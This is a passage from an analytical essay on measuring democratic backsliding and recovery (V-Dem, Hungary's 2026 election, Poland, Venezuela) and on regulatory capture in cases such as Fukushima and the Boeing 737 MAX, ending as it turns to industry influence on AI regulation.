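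### Are the experts too gloomy?

Expert ratings might also fall because the experts have become more pessimistic, a possibility Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at measures that require less judgment, such as how often governments lose elections, how close the results are, and whether leaders escape term limits, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. According to FREE Policy Briefs, they did identify Hungary, Poland and Venezuela as declining on both expert ratings and these measures.

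A shared mood is a serious problem because adding experts doesn't remove it. Suppose each expert's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n ratings then has a standard deviation of

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If experts' errors are independent, averaging 25 ratings reduces the standard error to 0.2 times that of a single expert. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the standard error is 0.57 times a single expert's, and adding more experts can never bring it below 0.55. V-Dem's model corrects for differences between experts, but if all of them become stricter at once, the shift looks like a change in the countries they rate. Experts read the same news and one another's work, and once "democratic backsliding" has become a familiar story, they may start to recognize it in ambiguous events.

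Knutsen and co-authors replied in 2024 that they found no sign of such a bias growing over time in V-Dem's ratings. They also argued that objective indicators involve choices, since someone has to decide which facts count as evidence of democracy. Little and Meng's indicators mostly cover elections and leaders, while much recent backsliding has affected the press and civil society.

Objective indicators can also point in the wrong direction. Fidesz's vote share fell between 2010 and 2014, which would normally suggest a more competitive system, yet the party kept its two-thirds majority. The number of jailed journalists may fall after a government has bought or closed the newspapers that criticized it.

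Measures such as how often governments lose elections can be too coarse to detect a real decline. Imagine 100 democracies that each vote every four years, with governments losing 30% of elections. Leaders in ten of the countries then tilt the rules so that they lose only 15%. The worldwide rate drops from 30% to 28.5%. A decade has about 250 elections, so chance alone moves the rate by about three percentage points, enough to hide the change. Results from a single country are even weaker evidence. A government facing fair elections would win three in a row about 34% of the time, compared with 61% for a government that had tilted the rules.

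That doesn't settle the matter in the experts' favour, because if many leaders were rigging elections effectively, governments should eventually start losing less often. The longer this fails to happen, the stronger Little and Meng's case becomes. The commentary by V-Dem's four investigators suggests a partial reconciliation. Among countries that still hold elections, average election quality has barely changed over the past decade, while freedom of expression and association has declined. Both sides may therefore be right about what they measured. If so, the damage would be mainly to societies' ability to notice harms, and less so far to voters' ability to remove a government.

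### Avoiding decline and surviving it

A democracy can be resilient by never starting to decline, or by stopping its decline before it becomes an autocracy. *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020; article version 2021) distinguishes the two and identifies 96 episodes of substantial decline in democracies across 70 countries between 1900 and 2019. Such episodes were uncommon, but only 19 of them, about one in five, ended without democracy breaking down.

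Boese and colleagues modelled the onset of decline and the survival of democracy as two linked stages, because the democracies that start to decline are not a random sample. A country that declines despite strong courts probably has some other weakness, so comparing only declining countries could make courts look less useful than they are. The study found that stronger checks on the executive and higher incomes were associated with a lower risk that decline would begin. Once decline had begun, democracy was more likely to survive in countries with durable judicial checks, long democratic experience and democratic neighbours.

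These are correlations, and would-be autocrats may be more likely to try where the courts are already weak. But the finding about courts fits the early attacks on the highest court in Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela and Poland. The V-Dem Institute's 2025 policy brief also reports that parliaments can do very little once a decline is under way. That makes sense where the leader controls parliament, as is usual in executive aggrandizement, but South Korea's parliament helped stop the president's self-coup in 2024.

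The one-in-five figure is sensitive to changes in the data and the rules for classifying episodes. The V-Dem Institute later counted only nine democracies that avoided breakdown between 1900 and 2023, or 11%. Requiring a substantial loss also excludes declines that people stopped early. If courts or voters block a leader after a loss of 0.05, the country isn't counted, even though it has shown the resilience that the researchers want to study.

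Breakdown means that a country has crossed V-Dem's line between democracy and autocracy, but the country may still be able to correct itself, and many later cross back. Hungary crossed the line in 2018. Its score in 2025 was 0.32, close to those of Nigeria and Thailand, but in 2026 its voters removed the government in an election. By Popper's criterion, Hungary still had the most important means of correction when V-Dem classified it as an autocracy. Conversely, a country may score well only because no leader has seriously tested its institutions.

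### What a direct measure would record

A direct measure would track the outcomes of actual harms and disputes. For courts, one could take all important cases against the government and record how often it lost, whether it obeyed, and how long that took. V-Dem already asks experts whether governments comply with court rulings, but compliance alone is misleading. Suppose courts in one country rule against the government in 30 of 100 cases, and it obeys 27 times. In a second country, courts rule against the government in 5 of 100 cases, and it obeys every time. The second country has perfect compliance but only 5 corrections, compared with 27 in the first.

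The number of court cases a government loses would still need interpretation. It may be low because the government breaks few laws or because people who expect to lose have stopped suing. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by comparing similar disputes, such as challenges to the dismissal of officials. They could also check whether the winners got the remedy, since a ruling can come too late, as it did for most of the judges Hungary forced into early retirement.

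The time from exposure to remedy would cover all five steps. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the accident. South Korea lifted martial law within hours but was still trying those responsible two years later, so researchers would have to record the time taken to stop a harm separately from the time taken to punish the people responsible.

A measure of how quickly a society corrects harms would have to include those that nobody has remedied yet. Suppose newspapers expose ten abuses. Six end after an average of 1.5 years, and four are still continuing after five years each. The correction rate is the number of remedies divided by the total years of waiting, 6/(9 + 20), or about 0.21 a year. Leaving out the unresolved cases would give 6/9, or about 0.67 a year, which is about three times too high.

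A measure based on exposed harms would miss those that nobody exposes, and a government can improve its score by closing newspapers or interfering with official statistics. Independent audits of randomly chosen hospitals, factories or public contracts would help show how many problems the usual institutions had missed. Researchers could also send the same routine complaint to many agencies and time the replies. That would test ordinary administration better than it would test a court's willingness to defy a president, which may not be visible until a president forces a confrontation.

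## How often democratic decline is reversed, and whether recovery lasts

Estimates of how often countries recover from democratic decline range from about half the time to almost never, mainly because researchers count different things.

V-Dem's researchers define a U-turn as a fall of at least 0.1 in a country's electoral democracy score, followed by a rise of at least 0.1 that starts within five years of the end of the fall. Nord (2025), of the V-Dem Institute, counts 198 declines between 1900 and 2023, of which 102, or 52%, became U-turns. For the last 30 years the share is 73%.

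Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) report in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that nearly 90% of recoveries since 1994 have failed. They count a recovery as failed if the country's electoral score drops by more than 0.05 within five years of its return to democracy.

Somer and McCoy study 25 countries where elected governments have gradually eroded democracy since 1990. Only four regained their original liberal democracy score, and only Sri Lanka kept it for more than five years. Guatemala, Poland and Czechia recovered too recently to know whether their recoveries will last, and Czech voters have already brought back Andrej Babiš, who led the earlier decline. Another six countries, including Serbia and Moldova, started to recover and then declined again.

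| Study | Declines or recoveries counted | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord | All large declines, 1900 to 2023 | A linked rise of at least 0.1 | 52% |
| V-Dem Institute | Declines that began in democracies, 1900 to 2023 | A U-turn after democracy broke down | 46% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Recoveries since 1994 that reached democracy | No drop above 0.05 in five years | About 10% |
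| Somer and McCoy | Gradual declines since 1990 | Original score regained | 4 of 25 countries, one of them for over five years |

### Why the counts differ

An autocracy that becomes harsher and then relaxes can count as a U-turn without ever holding a fair election. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the V-Dem data, in which 54 of 98 U-turns began in autocracies and 48 of the 98 ended in autocracies.

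The V-Dem counts also include coups, wars and foreign occupations, such as the occupation of Denmark from 1940 to 1945, whereas Somer and McCoy leave out sudden declines. Nord and colleagues suggest that a short coup may be easier to undo because the suspended parliament and courts can resume work with their experience intact. Gradual dismantling replaces the people in those institutions and weakens the organizations that might resist.

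The high recent share also depends on leaving out declines that are still under way. In the 2024 paper, 32 of the 46 declines that had finished since the mid-1990s ended in turnarounds, or 70%. Another 40 were continuing at the end of 2022. The share will be 37% (32 of 86) if none of those countries recovers and 84% if all do. The 70% is probably too high, because V-Dem counts a decline as finished as soon as a country improves markedly, but usually only after five years of stagnation if the country settles into autocracy.

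Bianchi and colleagues' percentages don't match the counts in their text, 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 since. They report that two of the later recoveries lasted, or 10.5%, but 10.5% is 2 of 19. Five of the 21 ended in 2022, too recently for a five-year check, so the figure should be 2 of 16, or 12.5%. Their figure for the earlier period, 81.8%, would fit 18 of 22 but is impossible with 19 cases, where the nearest shares are 79% and 84%. Even with these corrections, recoveries before 1994 lasted far more often than later ones.

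The contrast is harder to interpret. Many of the earlier recoveries followed the liberation of European countries from Nazi occupation, which removed the people responsible in a way that an election does not. A drop of 0.05 is only half of what V-Dem requires for a new decline, so some of the 14 failures may be small drops in countries that remained democratic. But the test can also be too lenient. The two recoveries that passed it were in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

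Somer and McCoy count Sri Lanka as a success, while Bianchi and colleagues treat it as a warning. Maithripala Sirisena defeated President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 and promised to limit the presidency, but Rajapaksa's loyalists still staffed many institutions. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed the prime minister and appointed Rajapaksa instead. That attempt failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency the next year. Both verdicts can follow from the studies' rules. A country whose democracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.35, recovered to 0.60 and then slipped to 0.52 would still be above its original level, as Somer and McCoy require, but would have lost more than the 0.05 that Bianchi and colleagues allow.

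### Why recoveries fail

Bianchi and colleagues put much of the blame on holdovers, the officials and rules that a former government leaves behind and that can still block its successor. They also point to weaker foreign support for democracy and winners who find the powers they inherit useful. The 2024 V-Dem paper's opening example of a turnaround was Zambia, where voters had replaced an increasingly authoritarian president with Hakainde Hichilema in 2021. His government decriminalized criticism of the president, but later stopped opposition parties from organizing and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. In the *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord and colleagues use Zambia to illustrate how fragile U-turns can be.

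An institution that stops one abuse may later commit another. Peru's Congress defeated President Castillo's self-coup in 2022, but then brought the Constitutional Court and the ombudsman's office under its influence and shielded its own members from investigation.

Wealthy democracies can also relapse after a recovery. In January 2025 the V-Dem Institute listed the United States among countries that had stopped a decline before democracy broke down, but the country's score fell sharply later that year. In *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, Kaufman (2025) counts the United States among the "recovering backsliders" with troubling records because Donald Trump returned to office after Joe Biden's single term.

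### Whether reversal becomes harder with time

The V-Dem Institute found that no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after more than a decade of decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia. In successful cases, the decline stopped after about four years on average and was reversed after about six. The institute concludes that reversal becomes nearly impossible after ten years and urges opponents of the decline to act within one election cycle.

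The definition of a U-turn excludes recoveries that begin more than five years after the decline ends. Argentina's military took power in 1976 and left in 1983, but the return to democracy doesn't count as part of a U-turn because it began six years after the decline ended.

A deeper problem is that the easy cases are reversed first, which can produce exactly the same data as entrenchment. Suppose that each country's correction rate never changes, but that rates vary between countries, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.3 a year. The share of declines still unreversed after t years is then

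S(t) = 1/(1 + 0.3t).

Now suppose that all countries start with the same correction rate of 0.3 a year, but that the rate falls to 0.3/(1 + 0.3t) after t years as rulers disable the courts and the press. The share of declines still unreversed is exactly the same as in the previous case. In both cases, a quarter of the declines remain after ten years, and the observed correction rate has dropped to 0.075 a year.

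Only the second process is entrenchment, but researchers can't distinguish it from the first using pooled data with one decline per country. Repeated declines within one country would help separate the two, but few countries have had as many turnarounds as Argentina, which had five between 1930 and 1974. Evidence from within a single case is often better, such as the Venezuelan tribunal's nullification of the opposition's 2015 victory.

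### Hungary in 2026

Hungary may become the clearest exception to the ten-year pattern. On April 12, 2026, after 16 years of Fidesz rule, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of 199 parliamentary seats. Magyar had been almost unknown three years earlier, according to *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (2026). Four days before the vote, Somer and McCoy had listed Hungary among the countries still in decline.

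Fidesz designed an electoral system that gives a large bonus to the leading party, and in 2026 Tisza received that bonus. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski 2026) compares Hungary's last two elections. In 2022 Fidesz won 54% of the vote and 68% of the seats. In 2026 Tisza won 54% of the vote and about 70% of the seats, while Fidesz got 38% of the vote and 26% of the seats. Turnout rose from about 70% to 79%.

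The single round of voting had hurt the opposition when it was divided, but this time most of Fidesz's opponents united behind one party before the election. According to Südosteuropa-Gesellschaft (2026), a German society for research on south-eastern Europe, no left-wing, liberal or green party entered the new parliament. Besides Fidesz and the main opposition party, only the radical-right Mi Hazánk won seats. Fidesz had skewed the rules for turning votes into seats in its own favour, but it gave up power after losing the vote, unlike Venezuela's government in 2024.

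The bonus also gave Tisza the two-thirds majority it needed to remove the officials and rules that Fidesz had left behind.

Magyar's government took office on May 12. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past service, which in practice bars Orbán from returning to the post, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW.

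The government published a much larger amendment on June 22 and gave the public five days to comment. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), the proposal would end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz parliament had elected in 2024. It would also limit members of parliament to 12 years, starting with the next election, and set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which would remove the court's president, Péter Polt. Stan reported in *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria* (2026) that parliament passed the amendment on July 13.

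President Sulyok had refused to resign, and his term was supposed to run until 2029. The constitution allowed for impeachment, but the Constitutional Court would have conducted it. Parliament instead ended his term through a line in the amendment. According to Hartwich (2026), in *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way to clean up Hungary*, Parliament did not wait for an opinion that Sulyok had requested from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law. Baka has since replaced him as president, and the government has promised a longer public consultation on an entirely new constitution.

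Orbán did not take his seat in parliament, so he has not led the opposition there. In October, Sadurski still considered it an open question whether using Fidesz's methods against it would be good for democracy. The election restored voters' ability to remove a government, but repairing the courts, the media and a depleted state will take longer.

### Poland since 2023

Allies of Poland's former ruling party, PiS, kept enough power after its defeat to hinder the new government's reforms. When PiS lost its majority in October 2023, its ally Andrzej Duda was still president and judges it had chosen still controlled the Constitutional Tribunal. Prime Minister Donald Tusk's coalition lacked the votes to override a veto, let alone amend the constitution. Bianchi and colleagues report that the tribunal obstructed Tusk's efforts to make public media less partisan. Duda used his veto and referrals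 to the tribunal against two bills that would have overhauled that court.

Tusk's supporters hoped that the 2025 presidential election would end the deadlock, but Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, narrowly won. His victory left the veto with someone aligned with the former government, although Polish voters chose him freely and he was not a holdover. Bianchi and colleagues warn that when holdovers prevent a government from keeping its promises, disappointed voters may bring back the party that installed those holdovers.

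Poland has nonetheless improved. V-Dem still counted it as democratizing in 2025, and Somer and McCoy count it as recovered. An index can rise because journalists and judges face less pressure, even while the government cannot repair the courts. Hungary removed its president and the head of its highest court within three months of its new government taking office, which Poland's government could not do in its first year and a half.

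### Turkey and Venezuela

Turkey has not had a comparable recovery and remains a stable autocracy in V-Dem's data. In April 2026 Somer and McCoy judged that the opposition may have slowed the damage but had not stopped it. Turkish politicians have deliberately told voters that elections are still winnable, while admitting privately how unfair elections have become. İmamoğlu's victories in Istanbul support the claim that the opposition can still win, but his imprisonment shows how the government can keep a popular rival off the ballot.

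Venezuelan voters rejected President Maduro in 2024, but he stayed in power until US forces seized him in January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, so his removal did not by itself put the election's apparent winner in office or replace the tribunal that had certified the fraudulent result. NPR's *What does normal look like in Caracas* covers the city a month after the operation.

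V-Dem counts recoveries brought about by foreign intervention as U-turns, so Venezuela could eventually qualify. Such a recovery wouldn't be evidence that Venezuela's own institutions could still correct the harm. Intervention also depends on the interests of the state that carries it out, so it is an unreliable remedy for other countries.

### The restoration dilemma

A government that follows the rules of a captured system may leave the capture in place, as Sri Lanka's partly did. Breaking the rules can be faster, but it weakens the respect for law that the government wants to restore and sets a precedent for its successors to break them too.

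The argument for breaking such rules is that they do not deserve the obedience owed to fair ones. Verfassungsblog's *The Case for Constitutional Disobedience* (2026) argues that disobeying a constitution may even be a legal duty when doing so serves the constitution's deeper values and rebuilds democracy. The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* argues that Hungary's reforms will fail if Magyar ignores how determined Orbán's allies are to stop them. This fear had some basis, since a former constitutional judge had proposed an emergency regime in 2025 to protect Orbán's system from a future government, and a pro-government newspaper had published the idea, according to Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Legal Restoration* (2025).

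Critics of Sulyok's removal object that parliament wrote a rule for one person. UnHerd's *Can Péter Magyar destroy Orbánism forever?* (2026) calls it removal by "legislative fiat". McCarthy (2026), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* that voters did not authorize Magyar to weaken barriers that had protected Hungary's sovereignty. Human Rights Watch accepts that the government has a mandate to undo Fidesz's stacking of institutions, but objects to the rushed consultation and the lack of due process. It compares the new retirement age to the one Fidesz used against judges in 2011.

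Hungary's government had the votes to amend the constitution, so it did not have to disobey it. The dispute is therefore about whether it should use that legal power against particular people, as Fidesz was accused of doing. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers the removals of Sulyok and Polt necessary but dangerous.

Some of the changes withstand that complaint better than others. The retirement age applies to every constitutional judge, and Fidesz had itself lifted an age limit in 2013 so that five judges it favoured could stay. The limit on prime ministers will eventually apply to Magyar too. The 12-year limit on members of parliament is less even-handed than it looks, since it has little effect on a new party at the next election but could exclude many experienced Fidesz politicians. The provision ending Sulyok's term is the hardest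 to defend as a general rule, although the alternative was to ask a court filled by Fidesz to remove a president the party had chosen.

Scheppele thinks the next election will be the real test of Hungary's recovery. Her priorities in ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary* are to reform the Constitutional Court, restore judicial checks and change the election law. Under a more proportional law, Tisza would probably lose the bonus seats that gave it a two-thirds majority, and so lose the power to rewrite the constitution alone.

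## Regulatory capture

An election can replace a government, as Hungary's did in 2026, without changing the agencies that inspect reactors or approve aircraft. If an industry steers such an agency's decisions, voters may not find out for years, because parliament, the courts and the press seem to be working normally.

### Why organized industries win

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A favourable rule benefits a few firms and spreads its cost over a great many people. Suppose a rule takes $2 a year from each of 100 million customers and gives $20 million to each of ten firms. Every firm can afford lobbyists to defend the rule, but an hour spent reading about it is worth more to a customer than the $2. Voters also judge politicians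 on many issues at once, so a politician who opposes the rule gains little support from customers and faces determined opposition from the ten firms.

Stigler expected industries to prefer protection from competitors over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to set stricter truck weight limits where railways' average haul was short and trucks therefore competed with them most. His results on occupational licensing were weaker, as he admitted.

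### A stricter test

Almost any rule benefits someone, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss (2014) therefore argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone who calls an agency captured should give a falsifiable account of the public interest and evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They also require evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers can infer the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. This is workable, although an industry may have helped write those statutes.

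Lobbying a regulator amounts to capture only if it repeatedly succeeds at the public's expense. Shared expertise isn't capture, since an inspector who learned about turbines at a power company can use that knowledge against the company. A regulator may also agree with a firm because the firm is right. One useful check for capture is to ask whether the regulator would have made the same decision if the same evidence had come from someone with nothing to gain.

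Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture. This requirement also excludes an agency that is too poor to run its own tests. Such an agency may be just as bad at correcting harm as a captured one, even if no company set out to weaken it.

Capture also varies in degree. Weakly captured regulation still does more good than none, but under strong capture the public would be better off abolishing the rules or replacing the agency. Carpenter and Moss add that industries often want looser rules and less enforcement, rather than the barriers against competitors that interested Stigler. They call capture that weakens regulation in this way "corrosive", and it is the kind at issue in both the Fukushima and 737 MAX cases.

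### The revolving door

Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the theories and evidence on how firms influence regulators, including through jobs, information and threats. Veltrop and de Haan (2014) write in *I just cannot get you out of my head* that he found officials who had worked in an industry were likely to be more lenient towards it. But firms may hire people who already agree with them, so leniency before or after a job in the industry doesn't prove that the job caused it.

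Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found stronger evidence of causation in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a study of more than a million American patent applications. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random among examiners in a speciality, and many examiners later join the law firms that file them. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which suggests that they were trying to keep other job options open. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign of lower quality.

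*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examines a US law that bars senior officials who leave the federal government from contacting their old agency on anyone else's behalf for a year. The ban applies only above a certain base salary, which was $172,400 in 2021. In records covering 22 million federal employees, salaries clustered just below the threshold at 33 agencies. The study estimates that 49% of staff at those agencies respond to the incentive, giving up about $6,400 in pay to avoid the ban. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, was exempt until 2013, and its salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after that. Once the ban applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold, who now had worse job prospects outside the agency, brought more enforcement actions.

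The prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that law firms defending companies against the SEC tend to hire the agency's tougher lawyers. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) therefore argues for rules that vary by agency and by the new job. Longer bans may achieve little. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by only 0.5%, partly because more officials would stay below the threshold.

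### Information, money and culture

Regulators often depend on companies for data, as do bodies that oversee AI companies. They can check a company's claims against those of independent groups, unless the company funds those groups. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched corporate charitable donations with public comments on proposed US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if it had received a donation from that company's foundation the year before. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely, and when such nonprofits commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule tended to be closer to what the company had said.

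Suppose a regulator is undecided about whether a pesticide is safe and consults two independent sources, each right 70% of the time. If both call it safe, the regulator should be about 84% confident that it is. If the second source is only repeating the first, the regulator should still be only 70% confident. Bertrand and colleagues concede that companies may give money to groups that already agree with them, without changing anyone's opinion. Even then, the regulator hears more from one side and may not know that the companies' money is the reason.

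Companies can also influence regulators by donating to politicians. After Congress repealed a law on utility holding companies, electric utilities could donate to political campaigns in 30 states but not in the other 20. In *Power Play*, Van Orden (2022) compared the two groups and found strong evidence that donations moved state regulators in the utilities' favour, with an estimated return of over 800%. That return could be a modest sum if the donations were small, and the states may have differed in other ways.

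The evidence on culture is the weakest. Veltrop and de Haan surveyed financial supervisors at two Dutch authorities, where about half had come from the industry. Those with longer careers in finance identified with it more, for example by saying "we" when they talked about banks. Supervisors who identified with the industry expected their boss to rate their work lower, unless they also identified strongly with being a supervisor. But a boss who shares the industry's outlook might not notice leniency. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this closeness is capture only if the industry deliberately brought it about.

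### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut the power that cooled its reactors. Three of them melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission found "regulatory capture" in the relationship between the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA).

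Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had known since 2006 that a flood could cut off the plant's power, but NISA never told it to prepare for one, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'*. Regulators also knew that plants needed reinforcement to meet new earthquake guidelines, but left the work to the operators' initiative, Scientific American reported. When officials decided that operators need not plan for a long blackout, they asked the operators to write the justification.

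The main failure was therefore that nobody enforced the guidelines, even though people inside the company and the agency had noticed the danger. The case meets Carpenter and Moss's test fairly well, because the guidelines give a measure of the public interest and the commission found that the industry had worked to weaken regulation.

The relationship between TEPCO and its regulator also helped to hide safety problems. In 2000 an inspector who had worked at the plant for General Electric told the government that TEPCO was concealing a cracked part. Officials gave his name to TEPCO and let the company inspect its own reactors. When the scandal became public two years later, TEPCO admitted to falsifying reports to regulators in 29 cases, according to Science 2.0's *Fukushima Report Questions US Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014), and its leaders resigned. The regulator, NISA, stayed inside the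 economy ministry. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres at the site, but the company did not give NISA that figure until March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the economy ministry and can apply new standards to old reactors. The commission's chairman had partly blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience". The energy policy site GEPR (2012) objected that capture is not "made in Japan". The new authority's record supports the objection, because its officials come from the same culture but have behaved quite differently. In 2021 they barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security failures, a ban that lasted more than two years. In 2024 they refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath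 it.

Parliament weakened the reform in 2023 by transferring decisions about reactors' operating lifetimes to the economy ministry. One of the authority's five commissioners had voted against the plan. Independence has also had a drawback. The authority discusses its rules with operators in open meetings, which discourages private deals. But International House of Japan (2026) argues that operators can hardly ask for more efficient rules in public, so they accept the authority's demands as "homework".

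### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long relied on manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. It used to appoint them itself, but under a system it adopted in 2005, the manufacturers select and manage them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees in this role who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. During development, Boeing made the MCAS software much more powerful. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had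 deceived those staff, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it, and there are honest reasons to delegate. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. US airlines had also gone more than nine years, until April 2018, without a passenger dying in an accident. Manufacturers lobbied for more delegation, which is the stronger evidence of capture. Congress expanded delegation in a law that took effect just over three weeks before the first crash. This was weak capture at most, since having the FAA was still far better than having no regulator.

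Before the first crash, the main failure was that the people checking the aircraft didn't notice the danger, because they lacked crucial facts and some were afraid to raise problems. After the crash, the FAA knew about the danger but failed to ground the plane. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China grounded the plane within a day, and the European Union soon followed. The FAA grounded it on the third day.

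In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve Boeing's choice of representatives and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. But in 2022 Boeing persuaded Congress to waive one of the law's deadlines, which would have required new cockpit alerts on two later versions of the plane, in return for other safety changes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts. Federal investigators blamed Boeing and found the FAA's oversight ineffective. In February 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing's representatives were still exposed to retaliation.

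The blowout doesn't show that the reforms achieved nothing, because they had concentrated on design and the blowout was a manufacturing failure. The FAA also reacted faster. It grounded the affected planes the next day, although nobody had died, and then limited Boeing's production.

### Whether capture entrenches itself

In both cases industry influence reduced the chance that it would be corrected, most clearly when Japanese officials exposed the whistleblower. But the capture did not become permanent, because Japan's parliament, American prosecutors and foreign aviation authorities were outside the industry's control and could still investigate or act. Capture of one agency usually leaves such bodies intact, unlike the dismantling of courts and elections in Venezuela. The evidence so far suggests that capture more often delays correction than prevents it.

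Capture can sometimes be reversed without a disaster. After Senate hearings in 1975 on the Civil Aeronautics Board's practices, Congress removed the board's control over fares and routes and then abolished the board. But the kind of capture Stigler described gives the firms it keeps out of the market a financial reason to oppose it. Corrosive capture can save every firm in an industry money, which leaves nobody in the industry with a reason to complain.

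If correction has to wait for a disaster, the delay can be long. As an illustration, if a captured regulator allows a 5% chance of disaster each year, the average wait is 20 years. If only every second disaster leads to reform, the average wait is 40 years, and the country goes through two disasters on average. Neither TEPCO's 2002 scandal nor the first MAX crash was enough to force correction. Even if every disaster leads to reform, adding an independent auditor with a 10% chance each year of exposing the problem and forcing reform cuts the average wait from 20 years to under seven, and about two thirds of corrections come before any disaster.

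Reactors and airliners are also favourable cases because their failures are public and investigators can usually find the cause. Lead, asbestos and tobacco killed people slowly, one at a time, and no single death led to an inquiry.

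## Industry influence on AI laws and oversight bodies, 2023 to 2026

Legislatures are still writing the rules for AI, so companies can influence what powers a future regulator will have. Regulators of Japan's reactors and Boeing's airliners, by contrast, already had rules developed over decades. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is also harder to apply to AI, because there is often no settled law yet from which to determine the public interest.

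### What researchers have found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts outside the companies that develop general-purpose AI. Experts pointed to agenda-setting, or influencing the questions that officials think about, in 15 of the interviews. A company might present regulation as a choice between safety and innovation, or publish a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers then use as a template. Experts brought up advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews, the funding of academic research in ten, and "information management" in nine. The last of these mainly meant withholding facts about AI systems or publicizing only flattering ones. Experts named donations as important at the time in only four interviews.

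Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US AI policy, although many were uneasy about the companies' influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which laws go against the public interest. The interviews are evidence of what well-placed people believed in early 2024, but not of which conversations changed which laws.

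Regulators could also lose control of a decision if companies overwhelmed them with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators. Their data exclude private meetings, and they didn't test whether officials followed the evidence.

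Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles. The count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of those from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The mechanisms also include governments adopting the industry's framing, which a government may do because it agrees with it. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs.

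### The European Union's AI Act

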